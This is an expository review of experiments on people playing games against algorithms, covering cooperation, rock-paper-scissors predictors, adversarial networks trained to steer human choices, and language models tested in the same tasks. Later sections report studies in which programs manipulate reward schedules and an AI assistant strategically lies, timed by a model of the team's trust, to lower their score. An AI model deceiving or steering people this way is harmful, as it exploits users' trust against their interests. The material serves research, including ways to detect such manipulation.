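- Always defecting: 120 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating pays more when δ is above 0.5, and defecting pays more when it is below. The students partly followed this rule. In the first round, 9.5 percent cooperated when δ was 0.1, compared with 76 percent when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues note that cooperation responded much more strongly to δ in their experiment than in earlier experiments between people. Their experiment had no human opponents for comparison, so other differences between the studies may have contributed.

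Even so, only about 65 percent of all choices were optimal, and just two students played perfectly throughout. Just over half went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess the final round. Sixteen students earned less than they would have by making the same choice in every round of every game. These mistakes did not come from misjudging the opponent, so telling students more about the machine would not have prevented them.

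### Learning to beat a program

People can also learn to exploit programs without knowing their rules. March found that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, people who played 100 or more rounds learned to exploit programs that played badly, and even some fairly sophisticated programs that were learning from them. In a market game with only a few sellers, people outperformed many simple learning programs but could not beat one that imitated. Sophisticated trading programs earned more than people in experimental auctions in 2001 and 2011.

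It is harder to establish whether people learn differently because they know the opponent is a program. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi compared 76 students in Trento, who knew they faced an adaptive algorithm, with 64 students in Lyon who played the same game against each other. Each student played 200 rounds. In Trento, half of the rounds were against a program that tracked how often the student chose each option and played the best response, and half were against one that also accounted for how its own past choices influenced the student. The researchers matched both programs' settings to the average behaviour of the Lyon students.

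One of the game's two roles has an advantage, even though both players earn the same in equilibrium. The favoured player's largest possible payoff comes from the option she should choose most often, while the other player has to resist the option with her largest payoff because she should choose it least often.

Students earned about as much against the programs as others had earned against people. In the favoured role, however, the better learners who faced programs took more account of how their choices affected the opponent than those who faced people did. Telling students that they faced a program may have caused this difference, but the two groups came from different cities and were not randomly assigned to their opponents.

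Students in the favoured role also earned more against the simpler program than against the more sophisticated one. Those in the other role, whose position prevented them from exploiting the simpler program, earned about the same against both.

### Caring less about what the machine earns

Public-good games are useful for detecting changes in people's concern for others. Players choose how much of their own money to pay into a shared pot. The group does best if everyone pays in, but each player earns most by paying nothing. March reports that contributions are around 50 percent lower when the other players are computers that replay choices people made in an earlier experiment.

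Giving to computer players benefits no other participant and can't encourage the computers to give more later, so researchers usually attribute what people still give to confusion about the game. The drop in giving when people play with computers therefore suggests that social motives account for about half of what people normally give, although it can't separate kindness from the hope of getting something back.

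Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, came closer to isolating how much people care about the other player. In nine experiments, people played four standard games about cooperation and a new one about returning favours, with either another person or an AI agent. They trusted the AI to cooperate, but they cooperated less with it and took advantage of it. A likelier explanation than mistrust of algorithms is that they cared less about treating the AI well. Predicting people better would not fully protect a cooperative machine from being exploited, because it would still have to decide whether to stop cooperating.

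In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a cooperation game with either a human or a bot. NYU Abu Dhabi's *New Research Suggests Robots Appear More Persuasive When Pretending to be Human* reports that the bots did better than human players, but only when they could hide that they were bots. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* reports that cooperation fell once the bots disclosed what they were. People may have expected less from a known bot, cared less about its payoff, or worried less about retaliation, but the fall in cooperation alone can't show which.

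Telling people that their opponent is a machine does not always change their behaviour. In a laboratory experiment on collusion between firms, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that people saw algorithms as more disruptive, but whether they knew for certain that one was present had no significant effect on collusion. The firms that used an algorithm earned less than their rivals.

### Punishing a machine

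*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) examined how people react when a partner lets them down. In the study, 148 people played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled as human and others as AI. In each round, the participant decided whether to invest money that the partner might not repay. A program decided every repayment at random, with a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance depending on the partner, so the AI partners were no more reliable than the supposedly human ones.

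At the start, people invested equally in AI partners and partners who appeared to be human. As the rounds passed, they invested more in the AI partners than in the apparently human ones, and were less likely to stop investing in the AI partners after a loss. After a successful investment, the label made no difference. When the partner appeared to be human, investment fell faster if repayment was less likely, but the chance of repayment had no significant effect on how investment in AI partners changed over time.

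This looks like a weaker urge to punish machines, but it may also reflect how reliable people believe their partner is. Withholding an investment hurts an unreliable partner but also protects the investor's own money. Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that people learned less from losses when the partner was an AI, which suggests that they were slower to conclude that it was unreliable. A clearer test of punishment would require people to give up some of their own earnings to reduce the machine's, as they do when they refuse to cooperate with an extortionate program.

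## Rock-paper-scissors against programs that predict people

Rock-paper-scissors removes most of these social motives, because the players have almost nothing to gain from trusting or punishing each other. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time with no pattern, so each wins, loses and ties equally often. But most people who play many rounds fall into patterns. Many repeat a move that just won and change one that just lost. A program can exploit habits like these without any theory of how people think.

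### The prediction loop

The program sorts a person's past moves by the situation in which she made them. In a simple version, the situation is just her previous move. The program then needs nine counts, which record how often she has played rock, paper or scissors after each of the three moves. Every round has three steps:

1. Look up what she has done most often after the move she has just played.
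2. Predict that she will do it again, and play the move that beats it. If two moves have the same count, pick one of them at random.
3. See what she actually plays, and add one to that count.

The table shows an invented ten-round match. The program has to guess in the first four rounds because it has no record of those situations.

| Round | Her last move | What she has played after it so far | Program expects | Program plays | She plays | Program's result |
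|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | (guess) | scissors | rock | loss |
| 2 | rock | – | (guess) | rock | paper | loss |
| 3 | paper | – | (guess) | scissors | scissors | tie |
| 4 | scissors | – | (guess) | paper | rock | win |
| 5 | rock | paper 1 | paper | scissors | paper | win |
| 6 | paper | scissors 1 | scissors | rock | rock | tie |
| 7 | rock | paper 2 | paper | scissors | paper | win |
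| 8 | paper | scissors 1, rock 1 | scissors (random pick) | rock | scissors | win |
| 9 | scissors | rock 1 | rock | paper | rock | win |
| 10 | rock | paper 3 | paper | scissors | rock | loss |

The program won one of the four rounds in which it guessed and four of the six in which it had a record.

An even simpler program, with only three counts (up, down and stay), would have done better here. Seven of her nine changes were "up", to the move that beats her previous one. The program would have predicted "up" from round 3 onward and won six of the last eight rounds. A program with more counts can detect habits that depend on the situation, but it needs more rounds to fill them. Over 300 rounds, a program that uses her last two moves has nine situations to count, and each comes up about 33 times on average. If it uses her last five moves, there are 243 situations, and each comes up about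 once.

A program can predict a person's moves accurately and still respond badly if it always tries to beat the likeliest one. Suppose a player will choose rock 41 percent of the time, scissors 39 percent and paper 20 percent. Over 100 rounds, a program that plays paper would average 41 wins and 39 losses, a net gain of two. Playing rock would average 39 wins and 20 losses, a net gain of 19.

### How much prediction earns

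Machines like this go back to the 1950s. In 1953, Claude Shannon described a "mind-reading machine" that played matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. D. W. Hagelbarger's 1956 machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 percent. At that rate, a machine would be ahead of about three in four opponents after 150 rounds, if all of them were equally predictable.

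Tian, Li and colleagues built a newer program around levels of reasoning in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019). The person wins when the choices match. A level-0 person copies the machine's last choice. A level-1 person expects the machine to avoid the choice she just made, so she avoids it too. A level-2 person plays the opposite of the machine's last choice, and a level-3 person repeats her own. A level-4 person makes the same choice as a level-0 person, and the cycle repeats.

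With only two options, each level either repeats or switches. After a win, for example, levels 0 and 3 repeat, while levels 1 and 2 switch. The program estimates how likely the person is to keep her current pattern after a win and after a loss, and updates these estimates every round. Even when it estimates her pattern with certainty, it plays the best response only about 95 percent of the time, which makes it harder to predict.

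Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that the two differed. The predicting program beat 27 of them, while the random one finished close to even on average. Winning 55 or 56 percent of rounds would be enough to beat 27 out of 30 people if they were all equally predictable. Someone who repeats or switches moves out of habit makes the same choices as someone who thinks in levels, so the result does not show that people think in levels.

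*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combined several predictors based on different numbers of past moves. One version had five predictors and followed whichever had scored best over the last five rounds. The other had ten and compared their scores over the last ten rounds. The 52 students who played knew that they faced an AI and earned money for winning. In matches of 300 rounds, the program beat more than 95 percent of them. It finished an average of 37 wins ahead of the 41 students who played the five-predictor version and 36 ahead of the 11 who played the other. In the most lopsided match, it won 198 rounds and lost 47.

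The program exploited the students in the strict sense, because it gained at their expense. A win was worth two points and a tie one, so a student who lost 37 more rounds than she won scored 37 points, or about an eighth, less than the 300 she could expect in equilibrium.

Hardly any of it came from students favouring one move. They played rock 107 times on average, scissors 97 and paper 96, so a program that always played paper would have finished only about ten wins ahead.

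Switching between predictors may not have helped. For the 11 students who faced ten predictors, Wang, Huang and colleagues also report what each predictor would have scored alone. The one that used the previous four moves would have beaten all 11 students, by an average of 48 wins. Those that used the previous eight or nine moves would have led by fewer than ten wins, probably because long sequences seldom repeat within 300 rounds. These figures are suggestive, since the students were playing the combined program and might have played differently against a single predictor.

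A program that finds a pattern in a person's choices must also respond to it strongly to gain much. Suppose a person chooses heads 60 percent of the time in matching pennies. A program that always plays the side that beats heads will average 20 more wins than losses per 100 rounds, while one that plays it only 55 percent of the time will average two more. But always playing the same side also gives the opponent a pattern to find.

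### Which patterns people can break

*Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) tested whether people can escape this kind of prediction. Each student played a randomly assigned bot, one of eight simple programs that all used the loop described above but tracked different histories. The students were told nothing beforehand about who or what they were playing. The analysis covered 192 students, who each played 300 rounds.

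The researchers measured each bot's lead, its wins minus the person's wins. The average lead ranged from roughly −50 to 50, depending on the bot. If a third of the rounds were ties, a lead of 50 would mean 125 wins and 75 losses. The table shows each bot's average lead divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the lead varied from person to person. These values follow from the published test statistics. A negative value means that people won more rounds than the bot on average.

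| What the bot tracked | Counts | People | Bot's average lead, in standard deviations | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts (up, down or stay) from the person's own last move | 3 | 21 | −0.50 | People |
| Shifts from the bot's last move | 3 | 26 | −1.19 | People |
| Moves after each of the person's own moves | 9 | 24 | −0.33 | Unclear |
| Moves after each of the bot's moves | 9 | 28 | −0.59 | People |
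| Shifts after a win, loss or tie | 9 | 22 | 0.01 | Unclear |
| Moves after each pair of both players' last moves | 27 | 25 | 0.49 | Bot |
| Moves after the person's own last two moves | 27 | 20 | 0.97 | Bot |
| Shifts after each combination of last shift and result | 27 | 26 | 1.11 | Bot |

Of the people who played the two three-count bots, 17 of 21 beat one and 22 of 26 beat the other. Against the two strongest bots, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 won or drew. The results for the first and sixth bots in the table are weaker, because the researchers ran eight separate tests and each of those two average leads would arise by chance about 2 or 3 percent of the time. The overall trend from three counts to 27 does not depend on those two results.

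The ten-round example shows why a three-count bot is easy to beat. After round 10, it would have counted seven shifts up, one down and one stay. It would keep expecting the person to follow rock with paper, so it would keep playing scissors, and she could win six rounds in a row by repeating rock. By then the count for staying would have caught up. She could get most of this advantage without knowing what the bot was counting, by sticking with a shift while it wins and trying another when it stops winning.

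A 27-count bot keeps separate records for nine situations. The winning response can differ between situations and can change at different times in each, so a single rule like this no longer works.

Brockbank and Vul also compared the bots' results with earlier games between pairs of people. They had used those games to estimate how far ahead a player could finish by exploiting each of the same eight patterns, and the estimates ranged from about 40 to 90 wins. Across the eight bots, average leads had a correlation of 0.958 with these estimates, so the bots did best when they exploited the habits that people showed most strongly with each other.

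The real bots unsurprisingly did worse than the estimates, which assumed an ideal opponent. But people also beat three of the bots, almost certainly by finding patterns in their play.

The reason the complex patterns trapped people is less clear. Brockbank and Vul favour the explanation that the patterns are too complicated to notice. But a larger set of counts can also capture simpler habits, so the 27-count bots may just have had more to exploit. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because people reported similar motivation whichever bot they played. Brockbank and Vul suggest showing people the bot's strategy throughout the game, to separate the difficulty of working it out from the difficulty of responding to it.

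### Detecting patterns in someone else

In a follow-up, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul ran one experiment in which bots followed stable patterns that people could exploit, and another in which bots exploited people's patterns. In both, people did well when the pattern was a simple shift from one move to the next and struggled when it was more complicated. The patterns people can detect in an opponent seem to be much the same as those they can change in their own play.

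Brockbank (2023), in *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions*, found that people who played each other showed complex patterns but that their opponents exploited only simple ones. People may keep their more complicated habits because other people rarely exploit them. A program that tracks longer histories can exploit habits that human opponents don't.

This limit may apply mainly to bare sequences of moves. Brockbank also studied people working with a partner on a physical task they understood well. They could work out how competent the partner was and even correct for the partner's mistaken beliefs about the task. Rock-paper-scissors gives people much less information, because nothing about the moves indicates what the opponent knows or wants.

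### Language models against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models that played the 15 bots from the 2024 experiments. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, and the other eight were adaptive. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against every bot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 had higher overall win rates than people, while GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse.

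Random play wins a third of the rounds, while a player who worked out one of the fixed rules could win about 90 percent. People won only about a third against the two bots whose next move depended on the result of the last round, and the three stronger models did better. Much of the models' advantage was speed, since they reached their best win rates sooner and people eventually reached similar rates.

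People and models all won less often against the adaptive bots. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of rounds, while the three stronger models won only slightly more than a third. The stronger models mostly kept these two bots from exploiting them but didn't exploit the bots much in return, even though someone who knew what such a bot was counting could win almost every round.

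Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs and repeatedly improves them, to see how the players differed. It searched for short programs that could predict each player's next move. For each player, they then examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models tracked which move the opponent tended to play after its own previous move, which takes nine. The program for GPT-5.1 used the opponent's previous two moves, which takes 27 numbers.

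None of these programs allowed for an opponent who was also modeling the player, so they describe both people and language models as level 1. The stronger models seem to have gained from keeping a better record of the opponent's habits, without extra steps of reasoning about the opponent's thinking.

The difference between people and models is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The program describing people also learned which moves had worked well after different combinations of earlier moves, so it could respond to the situation without explicitly predicting the opponent. A single program also had to describe all the people together, which could hide more complex play by some of them.

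The programs were also fairly close in accuracy, according to figures in *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, an account of the same study. A program's score is roughly the probability it gave to the move the player actually made, so random guessing scores 0.333. In predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, the model's own program scored 0.507 and the program for people scored 0.476.

The models also had an advantage in memory. Before every move, the prompt listed all the previous rounds and told the model to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the difference between three numbers and 27 may come from the written record, which a person with a notepad could partly match.

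Most importantly, these models played bots, not people. A bot that follows one rule 90 percent of the time is far more regular than a person, whose habits are weaker and may change once she starts losing. Since simple counting programs beat most people, GPT-5.1 plausibly could too, but Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues did not test this.

A person might also find patterns in a language model's play. *The Illusion of Randomness* reports that 20 language models did not choose the three moves equally often, although language models can correctly state that the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. When the researchers removed the meaning of the options, o1 favoured whichever came first and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the middle one. If a model kept such a preference during a match, an opponent could exploit it just by counting how often the model played each move.

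## A trained adversary that steers people's choices

The rock-paper-scissors programs predicted a person's next move and played the move that beat it. A program that controls the rewards a person sees can also change what she does later. It may give up a reward or an honest answer now to influence her choices many rounds later. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built programs of this kind and tested them on people in three tasks.

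### Training against an imitation of people

The method has three stages. First, a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of past rounds into each new one, learns to imitate people. It trains on records of people doing the task under ordinary conditions, learning to give higher probability to the choices they made.

Next, a second program, the adversary, practises against the imitation. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score over the whole task, so it can accept a loss in one round for a larger gain later. Training took up to 900,000 steps in the first task, far more than human volunteers could supply.

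Finally, the adversary interacts with new people. In two of the three tasks, the imitation keeps running in the background. It takes in each real choice instead of making its own, and updates its summary, which the adversary uses to select its next action.

Dezfouli and colleagues report that their imitations were small networks, with three units for the trust game and ten for the largest. They kept the networks small partly because an adversary pushes people into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where a larger network's predictions might be badly wrong.

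The adversary only needs to predict how people respond to what happens to them. The method does not count steps of "I think that you think" reasoning.

### Two options with equal rewards

The first task came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced in 2019. A person chooses between two squares 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a reward. The adversary tries to make her prefer one square, the target. Before every choice, it decides whether each square will give a reward, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

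Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who earned 40 cents plus a cent per reward. The 157 chose the target 70 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with an even split rather than a control group, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference.

Simulations against the imitation show how the adversary stayed within its budget. It usually began by placing several rewards in a row on the target, then placed them there only occasionally, which maintained the preference with few rewards. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where she was unlikely to find them. If she switched squares, it briefly placed more rewards on the target to bring her back. One simulated person tended to try the other square once and then return, so the adversary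 put a reward there just after she had left.

The adversary can hide most of the other square's rewards from the person. If it places all 25 on trials where she has an 80 percent chance of choosing the target, she will find only five on average. Someone choosing at random would find 12 or 13. The other square therefore looks worse to her, although it has just as many rewards as the target.

The adversary's tactics depended on what it had trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained one against Q-learning, a simple rule that adjusts its estimate of an option's value after every reward. In simulations, that adversary steered Q-learning to the target option 73 percent of the time, but it steered the imitation of people there only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human data succeeded 76 percent of the time against the imitation and 55 percent against Q-learning.

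Steering people's choices this way does not require a learned model of them. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written rule that won the competition. The rule places rewards on the target square in a regular pattern, with slowly lengthening gaps, for as long as the person keeps choosing it. If she switches, the pattern stops until she commits to the target again. The rule hides the other square's rewards much as the trained adversary does.

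Two versions of the rule, tested on 262 people, averaged 69.8 percent. This is practically equal to the trained adversary's figure, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same group of people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, written by the competition's organisers, concludes that quantitative models of choice shaped behaviour best. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rule's success, since the rule was based on a hunch that people like patterns. The advantage of training against an imitation may be that it works in other tasks without anyone having to find the right hunch.

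Being steered also cost people little money in this task. A person who always chooses the target collects exactly 25 rewards, and one who chooses at random collects 25 on average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that, among people who faced the hand-written rule, the least biased collected 28 rewards on average and the rest collected 24.6. The adversary met its goal, and most of its subjects lost about three cents compared with people who kept exploring. The loss would be larger if the target were, say, a worse product at a higher price.

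### Errors in a simple reaction task

The second task tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, a person sees a shape. They must press the space bar for the "go" shape but not for the "no-go" shape, which appears in 10 percent of trials. The adversary can change only the order of the shapes, and it picks an order meant to cause as many errors as possible.

This adversary relied only on how people in general tend to respond as the task goes on, because Dezfouli and colleagues gave it no information about the individual participant. When trials came in random order, people made more mistakes on no-go trials later in the task, so the adversary placed more of those trials towards the end. It still had to spread them out, because people who saw only no-go shapes for a while would become alert again.

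The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, about 23 percent more than the 9.5 made by the 770 people who saw a random order. The difference is about two errors in 350 trials. The analysis left out anyone in either group who made 32 errors or more. This cut-off is a reasonable way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it could also have removed some of the people the adversary affected most.

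### A trust game with two aims

In the third task, a person and a program played ten rounds of an investment game. Each round, the person received 20 units, worth one cent each, and could send any number of them to the program. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75, or 100 percent of the tripled amount.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a large repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries against the same imitation. MAX tried to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, while FAIR tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. In the experiments, 209 people played with MAX and 155 with FAIR.

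MAX repaid well at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75 percent to encourage them to invest more. A program that only maximised its earnings in the current round would never repay anything.

MAX earned more than either FAIR or the random trustee, but the random trustee was easy to beat because it gave back half of the money on average. A trustee with a simple rule, such as repaying generously at first and then repaying a quarter, would have been a better test of how much the learned model added.

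Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, put MAX's earnings from people at 273 units. Since each unit sent adds two units to the total, the investor's earnings follow from the amount she sent. If she sends I units over the game, the two players share 200 + 2I, which leaves her with

200 + 2I − 273 = 2I − 73

The investor could have kept 200 units by sending nothing. She ends up with more than that only if she sends more than 136.5 units, or about 68 percent of her money. Earning more than the investor isn't enough to make MAX an exploiter in the strict sense, because a trusting investor can end up with more than 200 units even when MAX takes most of the gains.

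FAIR instead had to balance the two players' earnings. If a person sends x units, she keeps 20 − x and the program receives 3x. When she sends fewer than five, she is ahead even if the program repays nothing, so it can't balance that round. If she sends ten, the program receives 30, and repaying a third would leave both players with 20. The program can repay only in fixed steps that don't include a third, but repaying a quarter in two such rounds and half in another makes the totals equal. FAIR therefore made large repayments early to encourage investment, then matched them more closely to the amounts people sent.

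The gap in total earnings was smaller with FAIR than with MAX or the random trustee. FAIR and MAX had trained against the same model of people, so this is good evidence that an accurate model of people can be used for a cooperative aim as well as a selfish one.

Equal earnings can still be a poor outcome for the investor. If she sends five units and gets nothing back, both players end the round with 15, which is less than she started with. FAIR would still get a perfect score for that round. In practice, investors did much better than that, and Zhang and colleagues report that both the investors and FAIR earned a lot.

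### Language models in the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the two-option task and the trust game with four language models, all now old, in place of people, and trained a separate imitation and adversary for each model. In the two-option task, the models chose between two planets in search of gold coins.

| Model | Chose the target without an adversary | Chose the target with one |
|---|---|---|
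| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were much easier to steer than people. They tended to settle on whichever planet first gave a reward and rarely switched, even after a run of failures. GPT-3.5, the oldest, explored more and was about as easy to steer as people.

The models ranked differently in the trust game. MAX earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, more than it took from people, but it ended with less than GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did when it played them. Those two invested little even after generous repayments. Their caution hurt them with FAIR, because investing so little reduced both sides' earnings. A model's resistance in one task therefore didn't reliably predict its resistance in the other, much as a player's depth of reasoning varies between guessing games.

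### An assistant that models a team's trust

The experiments with people leave out much of ordinary life. The programs could not make promises or explain their choices. Each person played for one short session, so she could not learn from earlier encounters or look up the program's reputation. In the two-option task she could not leave or refuse to choose, though if she had known about the adversary, she could have flipped a coin, which would have removed the bias without lowering her expected earnings below 25 rewards. In the trust game she could protect herself by keeping her money.

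*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting with more communication and a clearer warning sign. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, and talked among themselves. Each student then divided points among the three students and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points given to correct answers and then learned which answer was right.

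For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. After that, without telling the students, it tried to lower the team's score by choosing when to lie. It lied by backing the student with the best record whenever that student was wrong, which made the false answer more believable.

Each lie also cost the assistant some trust. One version of the assistant treated a student's trust as a draw from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain proportion:

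trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s·n_s, 1 + w_f·n_f)

Here n_s and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and the weights w_s and w_f set how strongly each kind of answer affects trust. If both weights are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or 0.69. The assistant had to decide whether the damage it could do with a lie now was worth losing some influence later.

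The other version replaced this formula with a neural network trained on how students had divided their points, and looked five rounds ahead. It predicted the students' trust better and did more harm. Scores fell clearly in the 13 teams that faced it, while the fall in the 12 teams that faced the formula was small enough to be due to chance.

The study compares the first ten rounds with the last fifteen, so tiredness may have contributed. No team faced an assistant that lied equally often but at random times, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from modeling trust and how much from wrong answers alone.

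The students did become suspicious of the assistant. Under the neural-network attack, they gave its answers steadily fewer points, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent the harm. They also found no sign that teams learned to rely more on their best member. The students got prompt feedback on every question, which gave them a better chance of noticing bad advice than most people have with an adviser, whose mistakes may take months to come out or never do.

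Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games with language models dividing the points. The models' scores fell during the attack too, but the assistant's answers were recorded, so it never adapted to the models.

### Detecting a manipulated reward schedule

If people can't easily notice a manipulated schedule themselves, an outside auditor might find it in records of their behaviour. George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They fitted networks of just four units to people's choices in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, then looked for each network's fixed points, the preferences it settles into when the same event keeps happening.

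In the two-option task, the fixed point for choosing one option without reward moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to 1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option again, the probability rose from 44 to 75 percent. George and colleagues report that the fixed points for rewarded choices did not clearly change. The manipulation seems to have worked mainly by making people persist with an option after it went unrewarded, which fits the fact that the adversary gave rewards only occasionally once a preference had formed.

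An auditor could fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. George and colleagues also say that 36 percent of people resisted, and that a person's starting point predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. If they measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point, part of that correlation would appear automatically, because people with low starting values have more room to rise.

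Telling manipulation apart from ordinary rewards is harder. Many harmless games pay out irregularly, and people may persist through losing streaks in those too. An auditor would need to know how often ordinary reward schedules shift people's choices in the same way, and would need records from before any manipulation began, which the company that sets the rewards usually holds.

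## Leading an opponent who adapts

A trained adversary can give up a reward now to change what a person does later. A person can do the same to a program if the program adjusts to her choices. In many games, one side gains by committing to a course of action and letting the other adapt, and that side is not always the better predictor.

### A market with a leader and a follower

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1 earns

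π₁ = q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

Firm 1's best response is to produce (12 − q₂)/2. The more one firm produces, the less the other wants to produce, so their outputs are strategic substitutes. If both firms choose at the same time, in equilibrium each produces 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 chooses first and firm 2 sees its choice. Firm 2 will produce (12 − q₁)/2, so firm 1 earns q₁ × (12 − q₁)/2, which is highest when it produces 6. Firm 2 responds with 3, and the price falls to 3. Firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. Firm 1 is a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first, knowing the other will best-respond.

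The leader gains 2 compared with the equilibrium, while the follower loses 7. The leader also has to keep to its plan. Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 could cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, but if firm 2 had expected this, it would not have settled on 3.

An AI that perfectly predicts a person's output and best-responds to it takes the position of firm 2. If the person always produces 6, she earns 18 and the AI earns 9. She may have worked out the leader's output or just picked 6 because it is half of 12. Any fixed output between 4 and 8 earns her more than 16. The most the AI can earn against an output of 6 is 9, so it has made no error.

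Prediction can still raise the AI's earnings, depending on the person's habits. Someone who expects the AI to produce 6, the middle of the range, will produce 3. The AI predicts this, produces 4.5 and earns 20.25, while she earns 13.50. Someone who thinks one step further expects the AI to produce 3, so she produces 4.5. The AI predicts this too and produces 3.75, earning 14.06 while she earns 16.88. The AI predicts both people perfectly, but it earns more than the equilibrium payoff against the first and less against the second.

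To lead, the AI would have to commit to an output, let the person see it, and wait for her to adjust. This fails if she won't adjust either. If both sides produce 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

### The advantage of not adapting

The game of Chicken shows the same problem more starkly. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The person's payoff comes first in each cell.

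| | Machine swerves | Machine drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Person drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Suppose a person always drives on and never thinks about what the machine will do. A machine that predicts this will swerve, because it gets 1 instead of 0, and she will get 5. Further reasoning would not help the machine, because her choice doesn't depend on what it does.

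The machine could announce that it will drive on. That would work on someone who listens and thinks about the consequences, but not on someone who doesn't reason about others at all, so in this game the ability to reason about an opponent makes a player easier to threaten.

The stubborn driver wins only if the machine can identify her as stubborn. Suppose one person in five always drives on and the rest swerve. If the machine has only these shares, its average payoff is 4 from driving on (0.8 × 5) and 2.6 from swerving (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1), so it drives on, and both sides get nothing whenever it meets a stubborn person. A machine with a good record of each individual would swerve for the stubborn ones, so it would get 1 instead of 0 and they would get 5 instead of 0. Everyone else would still get 1. Better data on individuals therefore helps the machine a little and the stubborn people a lot,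 which gives others a reason to become stubborn too, or at least to appear so.

### Teaching a learning program to yield

*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would lead a program that adapts. Its market was a scaled-up version of the one above. The price was 109 minus total output, but never below 0, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296 points per round. A leader produces 54 and earns 1,458, while the follower produces 27 and earns 729.

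The experiment had 681 first-time players, who each played 40 rounds against one of five programs. Of these, 550 played over the internet with a full record of past rounds, 81 played over the internet but saw only the previous round, and 50 played in a laboratory in Bonn. There were also 580 repeat plays. The laboratory players earned cash, while the internet players competed only for a place on a high-score table. All players knew that the other firm was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm it used.

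The table shows average outputs for the internet players who saw the full record.

| Program | How it chose its output | People's average output | Program's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best-responded to the person's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Best-responded to the whole record of her outputs | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | Moved by 4 units, and turned back if profit fell | 49.0 | 32.1 |
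| Reinforcement | Favoured outputs that had earned a lot before | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

The first three programs and the imitator also varied their choices slightly at random, to make them harder to work out.

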